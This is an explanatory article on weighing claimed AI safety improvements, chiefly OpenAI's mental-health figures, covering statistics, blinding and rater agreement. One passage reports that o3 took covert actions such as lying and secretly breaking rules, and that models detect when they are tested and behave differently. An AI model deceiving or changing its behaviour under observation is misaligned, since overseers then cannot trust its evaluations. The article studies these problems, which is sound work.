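# Evidence for claimed AI safety improvements: human ratings, pilot deployments and unpublished results

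## What a claim of improved safety says, and how it can be wrong

A safety claim about an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a statement that one version of it causes or risks less harm than another version, or less than some stated level. Developers make such claims when they release a new model, and vendors make them when they sell products that run on one. The claim is often expressed as a percentage. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that an update to its chatbot had led to 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's own standard in several kinds of mental-health conversation.

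The evidence for figures like these usually comes from human experts' ratings of the system's answers, a limited release to real users, or company data that outsiders cannot see. Clinical medicine faced the same problem long before AI did, because drug makers also test their own products. Much of the vocabulary for judging safety claims comes from medicine.

### The parts of a claim

In an invented example, a company runs a chat assistant that answers the public's health questions, and it announces a new version under the headline "Unsafe answers cut by 50%". To check that claim, a reader would need to know which old version the company used for comparison, since improving on last month's model is a different achievement from improving on one retired a year ago. The reader would also need to know whether the test used ordinary conversations or hard ones written for the purpose, whether the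 judges were doctors, company staff or another language model, and what written criteria they applied. "Unsafe" might cover only a wrong dose, or also a failure to send someone with chest pain to hospital. It would also help to know who did the analysis and how much the figure would change if the company repeated the test on new conversations.

OpenAI's announcement shows how much these details matter. It reported three results for the same update on conversations with signs of psychosis, mania or similar emergencies.

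| Cases | Older version | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent conversations with real users | GPT-5 as of 15 August 2025 | OpenAI gave no details | 65% fewer responses below standard |
| 677 responses in difficult conversations | GPT-4o, an earlier model | Psychiatrists and psychologists | 39% fewer undesired responses |
| More than 1,000 difficult test conversations | The previous GPT-5 | Automated grader | Responses meeting the standard rose from 27% to 92% |

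In the last row, substandard responses fall from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The reduction for the same update in the same subject area is therefore 39%, 65% or 89%, depending on the row. These figures are compatible because the rows use different cases and judges, and one uses a different older model. The company's figure of 65 to 80% matches its estimates from real use, but the clinicians' results alone, which ranged from 39% to 52% across the subject areas, would suggest a smaller improvement.

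A later announcement comes closer to the invented headline. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that "safe-response performance improved by 50%" in long test conversations involving suicide and self-harm. It gave no starting rate, number of conversations or margin of error, and no account of who or what judged the answers. If OpenAI meant a relative rise, the drop in unsafe answers depends on the missing starting rate. Safe answers rise by half whether they go from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, but unsafe answers fall by a third in the first case and by three quarters in the second. A rate that grows by half cannot have started above two thirds, so a relative rise would also mean that at least a third of the earlier answers in that test missed the intended standard.

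### Relative and absolute reduction

Let *p* be the share of the old version's answers that are unsafe, and *q* the share of the new version's. The absolute reduction is *p* − *q*, and the relative reduction is (*p* − *q*) / *p*. A fall from 2% to 1% and a fall from 40% to 20% are both relative reductions of 50%, but the absolute reductions are 1 and 20 percentage points. In every 1,000 answers, the new version gives 10 fewer unsafe ones in the first case and 200 fewer in the second. The same number remain in each case, and an assistant that still gives unsafe answers a fifth of the time may be unfit for release however much it has improved.

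*Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, a short paper on how doctors discuss risk, uses the same pairs of numbers for deaths under a drug treatment. People who see the relative figure perceive a larger benefit and more often favour treatment, according to systematic reviews cited in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* reports the same effect on healthcare workers. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* includes a standard example from breast screening, in which "reduces the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%" and "one fewer woman in 1,000 dies of it" describe the same data.

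AI developers have one decent reason to prefer relative figures. They often test on conversations chosen because models fail on them, so the absolute failure rate in the test is far higher than in real use. OpenAI warned of this about its own difficult conversations. A relative reduction seems to predict the change in real use better, but only if the update helps about as much with easy conversations as with hard ones, and somebody has to check that.

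### What a confidence interval adds

Suppose the company tests each version on 1,000 separate conversations and finds 20 unsafe answers from the old version and 10 from the new, which is the promised 50% reduction. Another 1,000 conversations would have given slightly different counts, and with numbers this small, a few more or fewer unsafe answers change the result a good deal. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated the test many times and calculated a range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. Here a standard calculation gives a range from a 76% reduction to a 6% *increase*, so the data are consistent with either a large improvement or none. If the counts had been 400 and 200, the range would have been a 42% to 57% reduction.

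The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were included in the test. It does not widen when the criteria are bad or the raters are biased.

Studies of industry funding show how to read such ranges. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on a widely used checklist for reporting clinical trials, cites a review in which industry-funded trials exaggerated treatment effects by 5% on average, with an interval from −6% to 15%. Since that range includes zero, chance could explain the result. In trials where the funder strongly influenced the design, analysis or reporting, the exaggeration was 12%, with an interval from 3% to 19%, which is harder to explain by chance. A separate review of 75 methodological studies found that industry-funded research reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other research (interval 1.19 to 1.51). These findings don't prove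 that a given company's figure is wrong, but they are a reason to ask who did the analysis.

### The vocabulary of a test

To support its headline, a company might first write 1,000 difficult health questions and have both versions answer them before release. This is an *offline evaluation*, a test on prepared cases outside live use. *Production traffic* is the conversations that real users have with the released assistant.

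Doctors, called *raters*, then mark each answer safe or unsafe against written criteria. Two raters may disagree over whether it was unsafe to tell a feverish patient to wait until morning. Researchers often report the raters' agreement as kappa, a score that corrects for agreement by chance. *Adjudication* turns the separate marks into one verdict, perhaps by majority vote or by asking a senior colleague. If the company later wants a language model to do the marking, it can compare the model's marks with the doctors' final verdicts. Those verdicts are then the *reference standard*, the answers treated as correct for the comparison.

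*Blinding* means that the doctors do not know which version wrote the answer they are rating. A doctor who knows that an answer came from the new, supposedly safer version may rate it more kindly. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, effects have usually been exaggerated in trials that could have used blinding but didn't, although some investigations found no such bias. Blinding hardly matters for an outcome like death from any cause. It matters most where the outcome involves judgement, and deciding whether an answer is unsafe depends heavily on judgement.

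Once the assistant goes live, the company can give some users the new version and keep others, the *control group*, on the old one over the same weeks. With *randomisation*, chance decides who gets which version, so the groups differ in age, illness or caution only by luck. In a pilot, the company can also randomise whole clinics (cluster randomisation) or run the new version silently in the background (shadow mode).

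The company has been counting unsafe answers, but the more important outcome is whether people come to harm, for instance by staying at home with a heart attack. The count is a *surrogate outcome*, a measure used in place of the harm or benefit of real interest. It may be a good substitute, but some users ignore bad advice and others misread good advice.

### Three ways a claim can fail

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts to AI a scheme that social scientists have long used to sort a study's weaknesses. The adapted version has five categories, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. Three of them cover most of what goes wrong with a safety claim: the measurement is wrong, the comparison is unfair, or the tested cases differ from real use. The other two concern statistics and openness.

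**The measurement is wrong.** The new assistant might halve its unsafe answers by telling everyone to see a doctor. If the criteria count only dangerous statements, this counts as progress, even though people with harmless questions now get no help. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index meant to catch this by measuring how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. More broadly, somebody must define "unsafe" before anyone can count unsafe answers. Wallach, Desai and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) that AI evaluators should borrow from the social sciences and debate the concept separately from the instrument that measures it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reviewed recommended practice across 52 studies, also says that a key challenge is ensuring that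 tests measure what they are supposed to measure. Even a flawless trial gives "a credible answer to the wrong question", in the words of *Principles and Guidelines*, if its outcome measure is poor.

**The comparison is unfair.** Suppose the company compares the old version's answers in January with the new version's in June. Fewer people have flu in June, so the questions are easier and unsafe answers fall even if the two versions are equally good. The choice of older version can also make the new one look better than it is. OpenAI's clinicians compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, so part of their 39% may come from the earlier move from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and not from the announced update. Randomisation removes many of these problems, but studies of AI have others. People in the control group may use another chatbot without saying so, or the developer may update the model halfway through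 the study.

**The tested cases differ from real use.** *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, measures how much this can matter. It looks at 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content in production traffic changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's usual test, made of prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted the direction of the change in 7 of the 13, about as well as chance. The researchers also took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the failures. This method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases, but it could still badly misjudge the size of a rate. One kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common in use as forecast.

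Part of the gap arises because models can often detect when they are being tested. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes a joint study by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, in which special training cut the o3 model's rate of covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules, from 13.0% to 0.4%. But covert actions rose again when the researchers removed signs of test awareness from the models' written reasoning, so some of the improvement may depend on the models recognising a test.

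Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations in real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The results seem to have depended heavily on what a model thought was being tested. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs in which they guessed correctly, but in only 22.8% of runs in which they inferred the opposite aim, resisting planted instructions. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones. Even so, a developer cannot assume that tests overstate its models' safety and adjust the results downwards. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026)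 makes it a standard question whether a study checked for test awareness. Such checks can miss cases, and Anthropic has acknowledged that its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

### Which evidence bears on which failure

Expert raters with clear criteria, figures for how often they agree, and checks of automated graders against a reference standard help show whether the measurement is accurate. They don't help if the test conversations look nothing like real ones. Control groups, randomisation and blinding help show whether the comparison is fair. Pilots, replayed conversations and observation of production traffic help show whether the test results hold in real use.

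Monitoring real use also has limits, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. Monitors miss some misbehaviour, the mix of users and tasks keeps changing, and a rare failure may take a long time to show up. OpenAI therefore also has AI agents search for situations in which a model misbehaves. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often users will encounter it. Outsiders can detect any of the three failures if they have enough access to the data and methods.

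*Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for a claim that stays within its evidence. The claim should state who took part, what they received, how much the outcome changed and with what interval, what the comparison was, and what period it covered. The invented headline might then read, "Among adults who asked about symptoms in March, random assignment to the new version lowered the share of answers that blinded doctors judged unsafe from 2% to 1%, compared with the version it replaced. The data are consistent with anything from a 76% reduction to a 6% increase." This still falls short of the template because it counts answers instead of reporting an outcome in people, such as late arrivals at hospital.

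## Expert ratings of AI responses on prepared test cases

The most direct way to check whether a new version of an AI system is safer is to give the old and new versions the same test cases and ask experts which responses are unsafe. The developer must make a series of choices when designing such an evaluation, and handling any of them badly can bias the result. The invented company whose chat assistant answers health questions would face all of these choices.

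### How to design the evaluation

The company can draw the test questions at random from its users' past conversations, or it can pick ones that models tend to get wrong. A random sample gives the rate of unsafe answers in ordinary use, but if only one answer in a hundred is unsafe, doctors will have to read about a hundred answers for each bad one they find. Hard questions turn up more failures for the same effort, but the failure rate will be far higher than in ordinary use. Either way, the company should fix the set of questions before anyone sees the new version's answers. Otherwise staff could drop the questions it answered badly and give a plausible reason for each. The questions also have to stay out of the new version's training data, or it could score well by remembering the answers.

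The doctors then need a rubric, the written criteria for marking an answer. Without one, each doctor applies their own standard, and the company can decide afterwards what counted as "unsafe". A general rubric might ask whether the answer recommends urgent care when the symptoms call for it, which leaves the doctor to decide whether they do. Criteria written for a single question ("tells the user to call an ambulance") leave less to judgement, but the person who wrote them can be wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a public set of test conversations, each with its own criteria. Two specialists independently wrote the criteria for each conversation and a third reviewed them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. Helpful and harmful behaviours carry between −10 and 10 points, depending on their clinical importance.

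Raters should know the subject, and their pay should not depend on the result. A doctor who helped to train the new version, for example by writing answers for it to imitate, may approve too readily of answers in that style. Before rating begins, all the doctors can score the same practice answers and compare their scores, which exposes misunderstandings of the rubric. If a strict doctor rates most of the old version's answers and a lenient one rates most of the new version's, the new version will look safer even if it isn't. Giving each doctor a random selection of answers, with equal numbers from each version, prevents this.

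Removing the version names doesn't always keep doctors from knowing which version they are rating. If only the new version ends every answer with a helpline number, for example, they will soon work out which is which. The company can check for this by asking them at the end to guess which version wrote each answer. If they do much better than chance, the blinding has failed. Doctors also tire, and they may grow stricter or more lenient over hundreds of answers. Showing the answers in random order spreads those changes evenly over both versions.

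At least two doctors should rate each answer without seeing each other's ratings. One doctor's mistake or personal opinion then shows up as a disagreement instead of affecting the result unnoticed. The doctors can settle a disagreement by discussing it, which catches plain mistakes, such as overlooking the patient's age, but also lets the more senior or more stubborn doctor win. Having a third doctor rate the answer without seeing the earlier ratings avoids that pressure. The company should keep the original ratings either way, so that readers can see how often the doctors disagreed.

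Even after a careful test, the company could compare different subject areas and older versions, count borderline answers in different ways, and publish only the best of dozens of percentages. To rule that out, it has to write down beforehand which comparison is the main one, when it will exclude a case and how it will count answers on which the doctors cannot agree.

### OpenAI's clinicians and its three sets of figures

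OpenAI evaluated its October 2025 update to ChatGPT against detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and the ideal and undesired responses to them. The guides covered psychosis, mania and similar emergencies; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Outside clinicians reviewed the guides, but OpenAI wrote them and used them both to train the model and to track its performance.

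More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal responses, analysed or rated the responses of different models, or gave general advice. OpenAI does not report how many of them rated responses, or whether those who wrote ideal responses also rated the new model. The company also estimated failure rates in production traffic and ran an automated test on more than 1,000 conversations in each subject area.

| Subject area | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Production estimate, compared with August GPT-5 | Automated test: compliant responses, August GPT-5 to new version | Automated test: reduction in failures |
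|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% fewer undesired (n = 677) | 65% fewer | 27% to 92% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer undesired (n = 630) | 65% fewer | 77% to 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% fewer undesired (n = 507) | About 80% fewer | 50% to 97% | 94% |

OpenAI put its headline figure, the production estimate, in the sentence that mentions the 170 experts, so a reader could easily mistake it for the experts' rating.

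News reports added to the confusion. DIGIT described the 52% as a reduction compared with "the previous model", although the comparison was with GPT-4o, which was not the version the update replaced. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) presented a 65% reduction in bad responses as an increase of about 65% in desirable ones. These quantities can differ widely. In the automated test on suicide and self-harm, for instance, failures fell by 61% while desirable responses rose by only 18%, from 77% to 91%.

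### Why the figures differ

The clinicians' use of an older comparison model probably doesn't explain why their figures are lower. It makes the gap between their results and the production data more puzzling. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that GPT-5 had already reduced non-ideal responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. If so, the October version should show a larger reduction against GPT-4o than against the August GPT-5. If GPT-4o gave 100 bad responses, a 25% reduction would leave 75, and a further 65% reduction would leave about 26, a total reduction of 74%. The clinicians found 39%. The 74% is only illustrative, because OpenAI may have measured the two reductions on different conversations and by different standards.

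The judges may explain part of the difference between the automated and psychiatrist ratings. OpenAI's automated grader applied the same company guides that the model had learned from. A model can get much better at meeting a written standard while psychiatrists, who may not fully share that standard, see a smaller change. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi similarly criticized OpenAI's mental health tests for a later model, which measure only whether a response violated company policy. The clinicians did not fully share a standard either, agreeing with each other on only 71 to 77% of responses.

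The production estimate also reflects more than the change in model. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributes the 65% to the improved model together with "additional safeguards". It had also begun moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It found the relevant conversations with a detector that misses some and wrongly flags others, so the result depends partly on which conversations the detector caught. OpenAI does not explain who or what judged the responses, or whether the two versions were in use at the same time. If they were not, a change in what users talked about could account for some of the difference.

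### What hard cases do to a percentage

OpenAI had good reasons to test on hard cases. It estimates that well under 1% of ChatGPT messages come from conversations that suggest psychosis or suicidal intent. Even in those conversations, bad responses may be uncommon. If 1% of an old model's responses were unsafe, clinicians rating 300 of them would expect to find about three, too few to measure an improvement. Hard cases produce enough failures to compare models, and a developer can run them early enough to fix problems before releasing the model. They also leave room to measure later progress, since a test that every model passes cannot show whether a new model is better.

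Test difficulty alone does not necessarily distort the relative reduction in failures. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 1,000 cases and the new one fails 50. If the company removes 800 cases that both versions pass, the failure rates rise from 10% and 5% to 50% and 25%, but the reduction is still one half. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar change to a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The company removed the prompts that all its models, including GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely.

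Choosing test cases because the old version failed them can show an improvement where there is none, since a model's responses vary from one attempt to the next. For example, a model that fails half the time on 200 questions and never fails on the other 800 will fail about 100 questions in one run. If the company keeps those 100 as its hard test, the same model will fail only about 50 of them on a second run.

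Comparing fresh responses from both versions solves that problem, but the new version may still have an advantage. The cases target the old version's weaknesses, and the new version may have others that nobody has written cases for.

OpenAI's automated tests are open to this objection. A system card is a document describing a model's safety tests, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers the October update. The company built its tests around cases in which its existing models did not yet give ideal responses. It created the mental health and emotional reliance tests for the October launch and ran them retrospectively on the August version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) adds that the test conversations are typically very long and contain undesired responses from past models. The model being tested therefore has to recover from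 mistakes it might not have made itself.

OpenAI has acknowledged the effect in another test. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares that model with two earlier ones on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and calls the earlier models' lower scores "expected" because the prompts had been designed to defeat earlier models.

In the October results, the reductions were 89% and 94% on the two new tests and 61% on suicide and self-harm, which OpenAI had tested for longer. Case selection may have inflated the two larger figures, or the update may have concentrated on problems that earlier training had neglected. The published data are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Case selection may also have affected the clinicians' ratings, since OpenAI says only that the conversations they rated were challenging. If OpenAI chose conversations in which GPT-4o did badly, even the 39% figure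 would overstate the new model's improvement.

### What a reader can check

| What a reader needs | OpenAI's announcement | System card addendum |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates of the older version | Automated tests only | Automated tests only |
| Confidence intervals | None | None |
| Whether clinicians knew which model wrote a response | No information | No clinician data |
| How OpenAI assigned responses to clinicians and settled disagreements | No information | No clinician data |
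| The test cases | Sample sizes, but no set of cases | A short account of how OpenAI chose them, without sample sizes |

The addendum does not even reproduce all the automated figures. In the announcement, compliance on suicide and self-harm rises from 77% to 91%. In the addendum's two self-harm tests, it rises from 87.4% to 93.3% for users' intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% for requests for instructions. Both starting figures are above 77%, so averaging them cannot produce the announcement's figure. OpenAI must have used different cases or a different scoring method for the announcement, but it does not explain which. Failures fall by 47% and 44% in the addendum's tests, compared with 61% in the announcement.

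The most serious omission from the clinicians' ratings is GPT-4o's failure rate. The three sample sizes add up to 1,814, which fits OpenAI's total of "more than 1,800 model responses", so they seem to count responses from all the models together. If half of the 677 responses on psychosis and mania came from each model, each contributed about 338. If the clinicians marked 135 of GPT-4o's responses and 82 of the new model's as undesired, the reduction would be 39%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 52%. With 33 and 20 undesired responses, the reduction would also be 39%, but the interval would run from a 64% reduction to a 3% increase.

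The higher counts are more likely because the conversations were hard. Both calculations treat the ratings as independent. The uncertainty would be greater if a few clinicians did most of the rating or if many responses came from similar conversations, and it would probably be smaller if both models answered the same messages.

Even with these gaps, the October version probably responded better, though the size of the improvement is much less certain. All three measures improved in all three subject areas, and the nonprofit lab Transluce later found that newer models from several companies had improved in obvious crises.

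### Later scores and changes of method

Sixteen days after the announcement, OpenAI published new scores for the same August and October versions.

| Automated test | October 2025 card: August version to October version | November 2025 card: August version to October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% to 92.6% | 25.1% to 94.4% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% to 97.6% | 68.8% to 98.6% |
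| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% to 93.3% | 89.3% to 89.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% to 89.0% | 85.8% to 94.3% |

The mental health result hardly changed. For emotional reliance, the relative reduction in failures stayed at about 95%, but the gain shrank from 47 percentage points to 30 because the August version did much better the second time. The improvement on self-harm intent disappeared. OpenAI did not explain the changes, and without confidence intervals readers cannot tell how far they exceed the normal variation between runs. Given these changes, a single run of the tests is weak evidence for a precise percentage.

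The November card also included a score of 46.6% on the mental health test for GPT-5 Thinking, a version that reasons at length before it answers. The October announcement concerned ChatGPT's default model, so its figures did not apply to every model a user might select.

By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 99.5% on the mental health test, so the test could detect almost no further progress. OpenAI also found that mistakes by the automated grader explained some failures in two of its other tests, one on jailbreaks and one on images related to self-harm.

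Until March 2026, each model supplied the next response in a fixed conversation. That month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced tests in which another system plays the user and reacts to what the model writes, so the conversation can develop in different directions. This is closer to real use and can reveal failures that build up over many messages. The old tests judged only the final response, while the new ones report the share of all the model's messages that comply with policy, so a conversation with 19 acceptable messages and one dangerous one scores 95%. The new tests were also too easy for at least one model, since GPT-5.2 Instant scored 100% on mental health when OpenAI introduced them.

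In the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026), OpenAI began marking which changes in its standard tests of forbidden content were statistically significant, using McNemar's test. The test uses only the cases that one version passes and the other fails, and checks whether chance could easily explain how they divide between the two versions. A fall from 90.4% to 82.7% on hateful content was not significant, but a smaller fall on sexual content, from 85.7% to 80.6%, was.

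The company's public announcement nine days later had none of this detail. OpenAI reported that "safe-response performance" in tests of GPT-5.5 Instant that spanned several conversations had improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, again without giving starting rates. The clinicians' results from October 2025 also include 39% and 52%, but as reductions in undesired responses.

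OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August 2026 update, warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and test cases change. For example, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.1% on the simulated self-harm conversations in March, but OpenAI listed it at 81.6% in August, about double the failure rate. OpenAI notes that it uses the latest version of each older model in these comparisons, so the model itself may also have changed.

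On the same test, the new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1%, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. The failure rate had tripled, and OpenAI called the decline statistically significant. But the company saw no increase in bad self-harm responses when it tried the model on real users, and it released the update while it continued to investigate the discrepancy. That decision is hard to reconcile with how it presented the October results, because if a large decline on hard simulated cases can fail to appear in real use, so can a large improvement. The real-use result is not very reassuring either. OpenAI had explained in its card for GPT-5.1 that such measurements have wide margins of error because bad responses are very rare and its trials with users are small.

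More recent figures are higher. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI's newer models followed its policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. That would mean about 93% fewer failures, but the company again used its own test, and the article does not name the earlier model.

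MentalHealthBench, released in September 2026, fills some of the gaps in the October evaluation. Outsiders can inspect its 1,215 invented conversations, and more than half of them concern everyday problems instead of emergencies, so a model cannot do well just by treating every user as a person in crisis. Diario TI reports that over 80 psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries took part. They mainly wrote the criteria, while OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol marks the responses, so the result depends on how closely that model's marks match those an expert would give. The mix of topics also differs from real use, so the benchmark's scores, like those from October, do not estimate ChatGPT's everyday failure rate.

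## Agreement between raters, and what disagreement does to a result

The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed on 71 to 77% of them, which the company described as "fair" reliability. Interpreting that range requires knowing how often they would have agreed by chance and what they disagreed about. Their disagreements also affect the reported improvement. Random rating errors make a real improvement look smaller than it is, while errors that favour one version can make an improvement appear when there is none.

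### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two raters give the same verdict. In an example from *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025), two obstetricians each classify 20 recordings of unborn babies' heart rates as normal or abnormal. They agree that 6 are abnormal and 11 are normal, and they differ on 3, so their raw agreement is 17 out of 20, or 85%.

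Some of that agreement would occur even if neither of them looked at the recordings. The first obstetrician calls 30% abnormal and the second 45%. If they handed out verdicts at random in those proportions, both would say "abnormal" for 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% of recordings and "normal" for 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5%, so they would agree 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement rises above that level, as a share of the distance to perfect agreement:

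kappa = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *o* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. The obstetricians' kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative when the raters agreed less often than expected by chance.

Cohen's kappa works for two raters and a set of categories. Other study designs need other measures.

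| Measure | When researchers use it |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Any categories, as a simple description with no correction for chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters who both judge every case |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more raters, who can be different people for different cases |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, including when some ratings are missing or the categories have an order |
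| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Numerical scores, such as 1 to 5 for empathy |

The ICC estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the cases. An ICC of 0.27 means that about 27% of the variation comes from those differences and the rest from differences between raters and from error. Researchers can calculate the ICC for a single rater's scores or for the average of several raters, which is more reliable because the raters' quirks partly cancel out. They can also choose whether to count a constant difference in strictness between raters as disagreement. If the ICC is clearly higher when they ignore such differences, the raters differ systematically, as Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) explain in *Intraclass correlation*.

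Low average agreement can be due to one unusual rater. With three more obstetricians in the example, the average agreement between pairs is 73% and kappa is 0.45. But one of the five calls 60% of the recordings abnormal, far more than most of the others. Without that person, average agreement rises to 88% and kappa to 0.75. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval around the kappa of 0.45 is wide, from 0.22 to 0.67.

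### What 71 to 77% could mean

Labels like "fair" are conventions. The statisticians Landis and Koch proposed the best-known scale in 1977, calling a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, but offered no evidence for the cut-offs. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* sets this scale beside a later version by Altman, which changes "substantial" to "good". The psychologist Domenic Cicchetti's 1994 scale uses "fair" for 0.40 to 0.59. A *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* adopts Koo and Li's scale for ICCs, which labels everything below 0.5 poor. A coefficient of 0.45 could therefore be moderate, fair or poor. Vanbelle and colleagues advise against such labels, partly because the agreement a test needs depends on its use.

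OpenAI reported raw percentages and did not name a scale. Converting the percentages to kappa requires the share of responses that the clinicians marked as undesired, which OpenAI did not publish. The table uses 74%, the middle of OpenAI's range, and assumes that two clinicians mark equal shares of responses as undesired.

| Share marked undesired | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa | Chance that a second clinician also objects when the first does |
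|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.48 | 74% |
| 30% | 58% | 0.38 | 57% |
| 20% | 68% | 0.19 | 35% |
| 15% | 74.5% | −0.02 | 13% |

In the last row, the clinicians agree on almost three quarters of the responses because most responses are acceptable, but they hardly ever object to the same ones. Raw agreement is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of cases that raters put in each category. The number of categories also matters. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents behave in risky situations, reports raw agreement of 77%, the same as the top of OpenAI's range, but an alpha of 0.74. Its annotators chose from more labels, so they were less likely to agree by chance. For a yes/no judgement, 77% agreement cannot give a kappa above 0.54 if both raters object equally often.

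OpenAI's figures give some indication of the missing base rate. If two clinicians each object to 8% of responses, they can disagree on at most 16%, and only if they never object to the same response. To disagree on 23 to 29%, they must object to at least 12 to 15% on average. The 39% reduction on psychosis and mania is therefore more likely to have been a fall from 135 bad responses to 82 than from 33 to 20, which would average only about 8%. The smaller counts are possible only if OpenAI required more than one clinician to object before counting a response as undesired, or if agreement in that subject area was higher than the published range.

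### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, published the details that OpenAI left out. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems including suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and ADHD. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of the messages.

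Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the rubric and practising on other examples. Each then scored all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them.

| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
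| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Every ICC for a single psychiatrist is below 0.40, which is poor on Cicchetti's scale. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICCs, but no factor reaches "good". The two factors most relevant to a safety claim, the likelihood and severity of harm, are among the three least reliable.

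A negative alpha, such as the −0.203 here, means that scores for the same response differ more than scores picked at random from the whole study. This happens if one rater gives nearly everything a 4 and another nearly everything a 2, so it does not imply that the psychiatrists ranked the responses in opposite orders. Their scores were close to this pattern. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A scored 4.

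Disagreement also varied by topic. The researchers measured the average distance between each score and the mean of the three scores for that response. It was 0.598 points for responses about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The paper describes suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, although hallucinations score slightly higher in its table, at 0.602. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at 0.137 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256).

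### Different philosophies, or a different reading of the rubric

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards about why they had disagreed. Rater A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and did not mark it down much for missing a chance to help. Rater B asked whether the user would go on to seek help, and considered a safe response a failure if it was so cold that the user would close the chat. Rater C looked for cultural context and wanted the chatbot to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The researchers conclude that the three hold different but defensible clinical philosophies, and that an average of their scores represents none of them.

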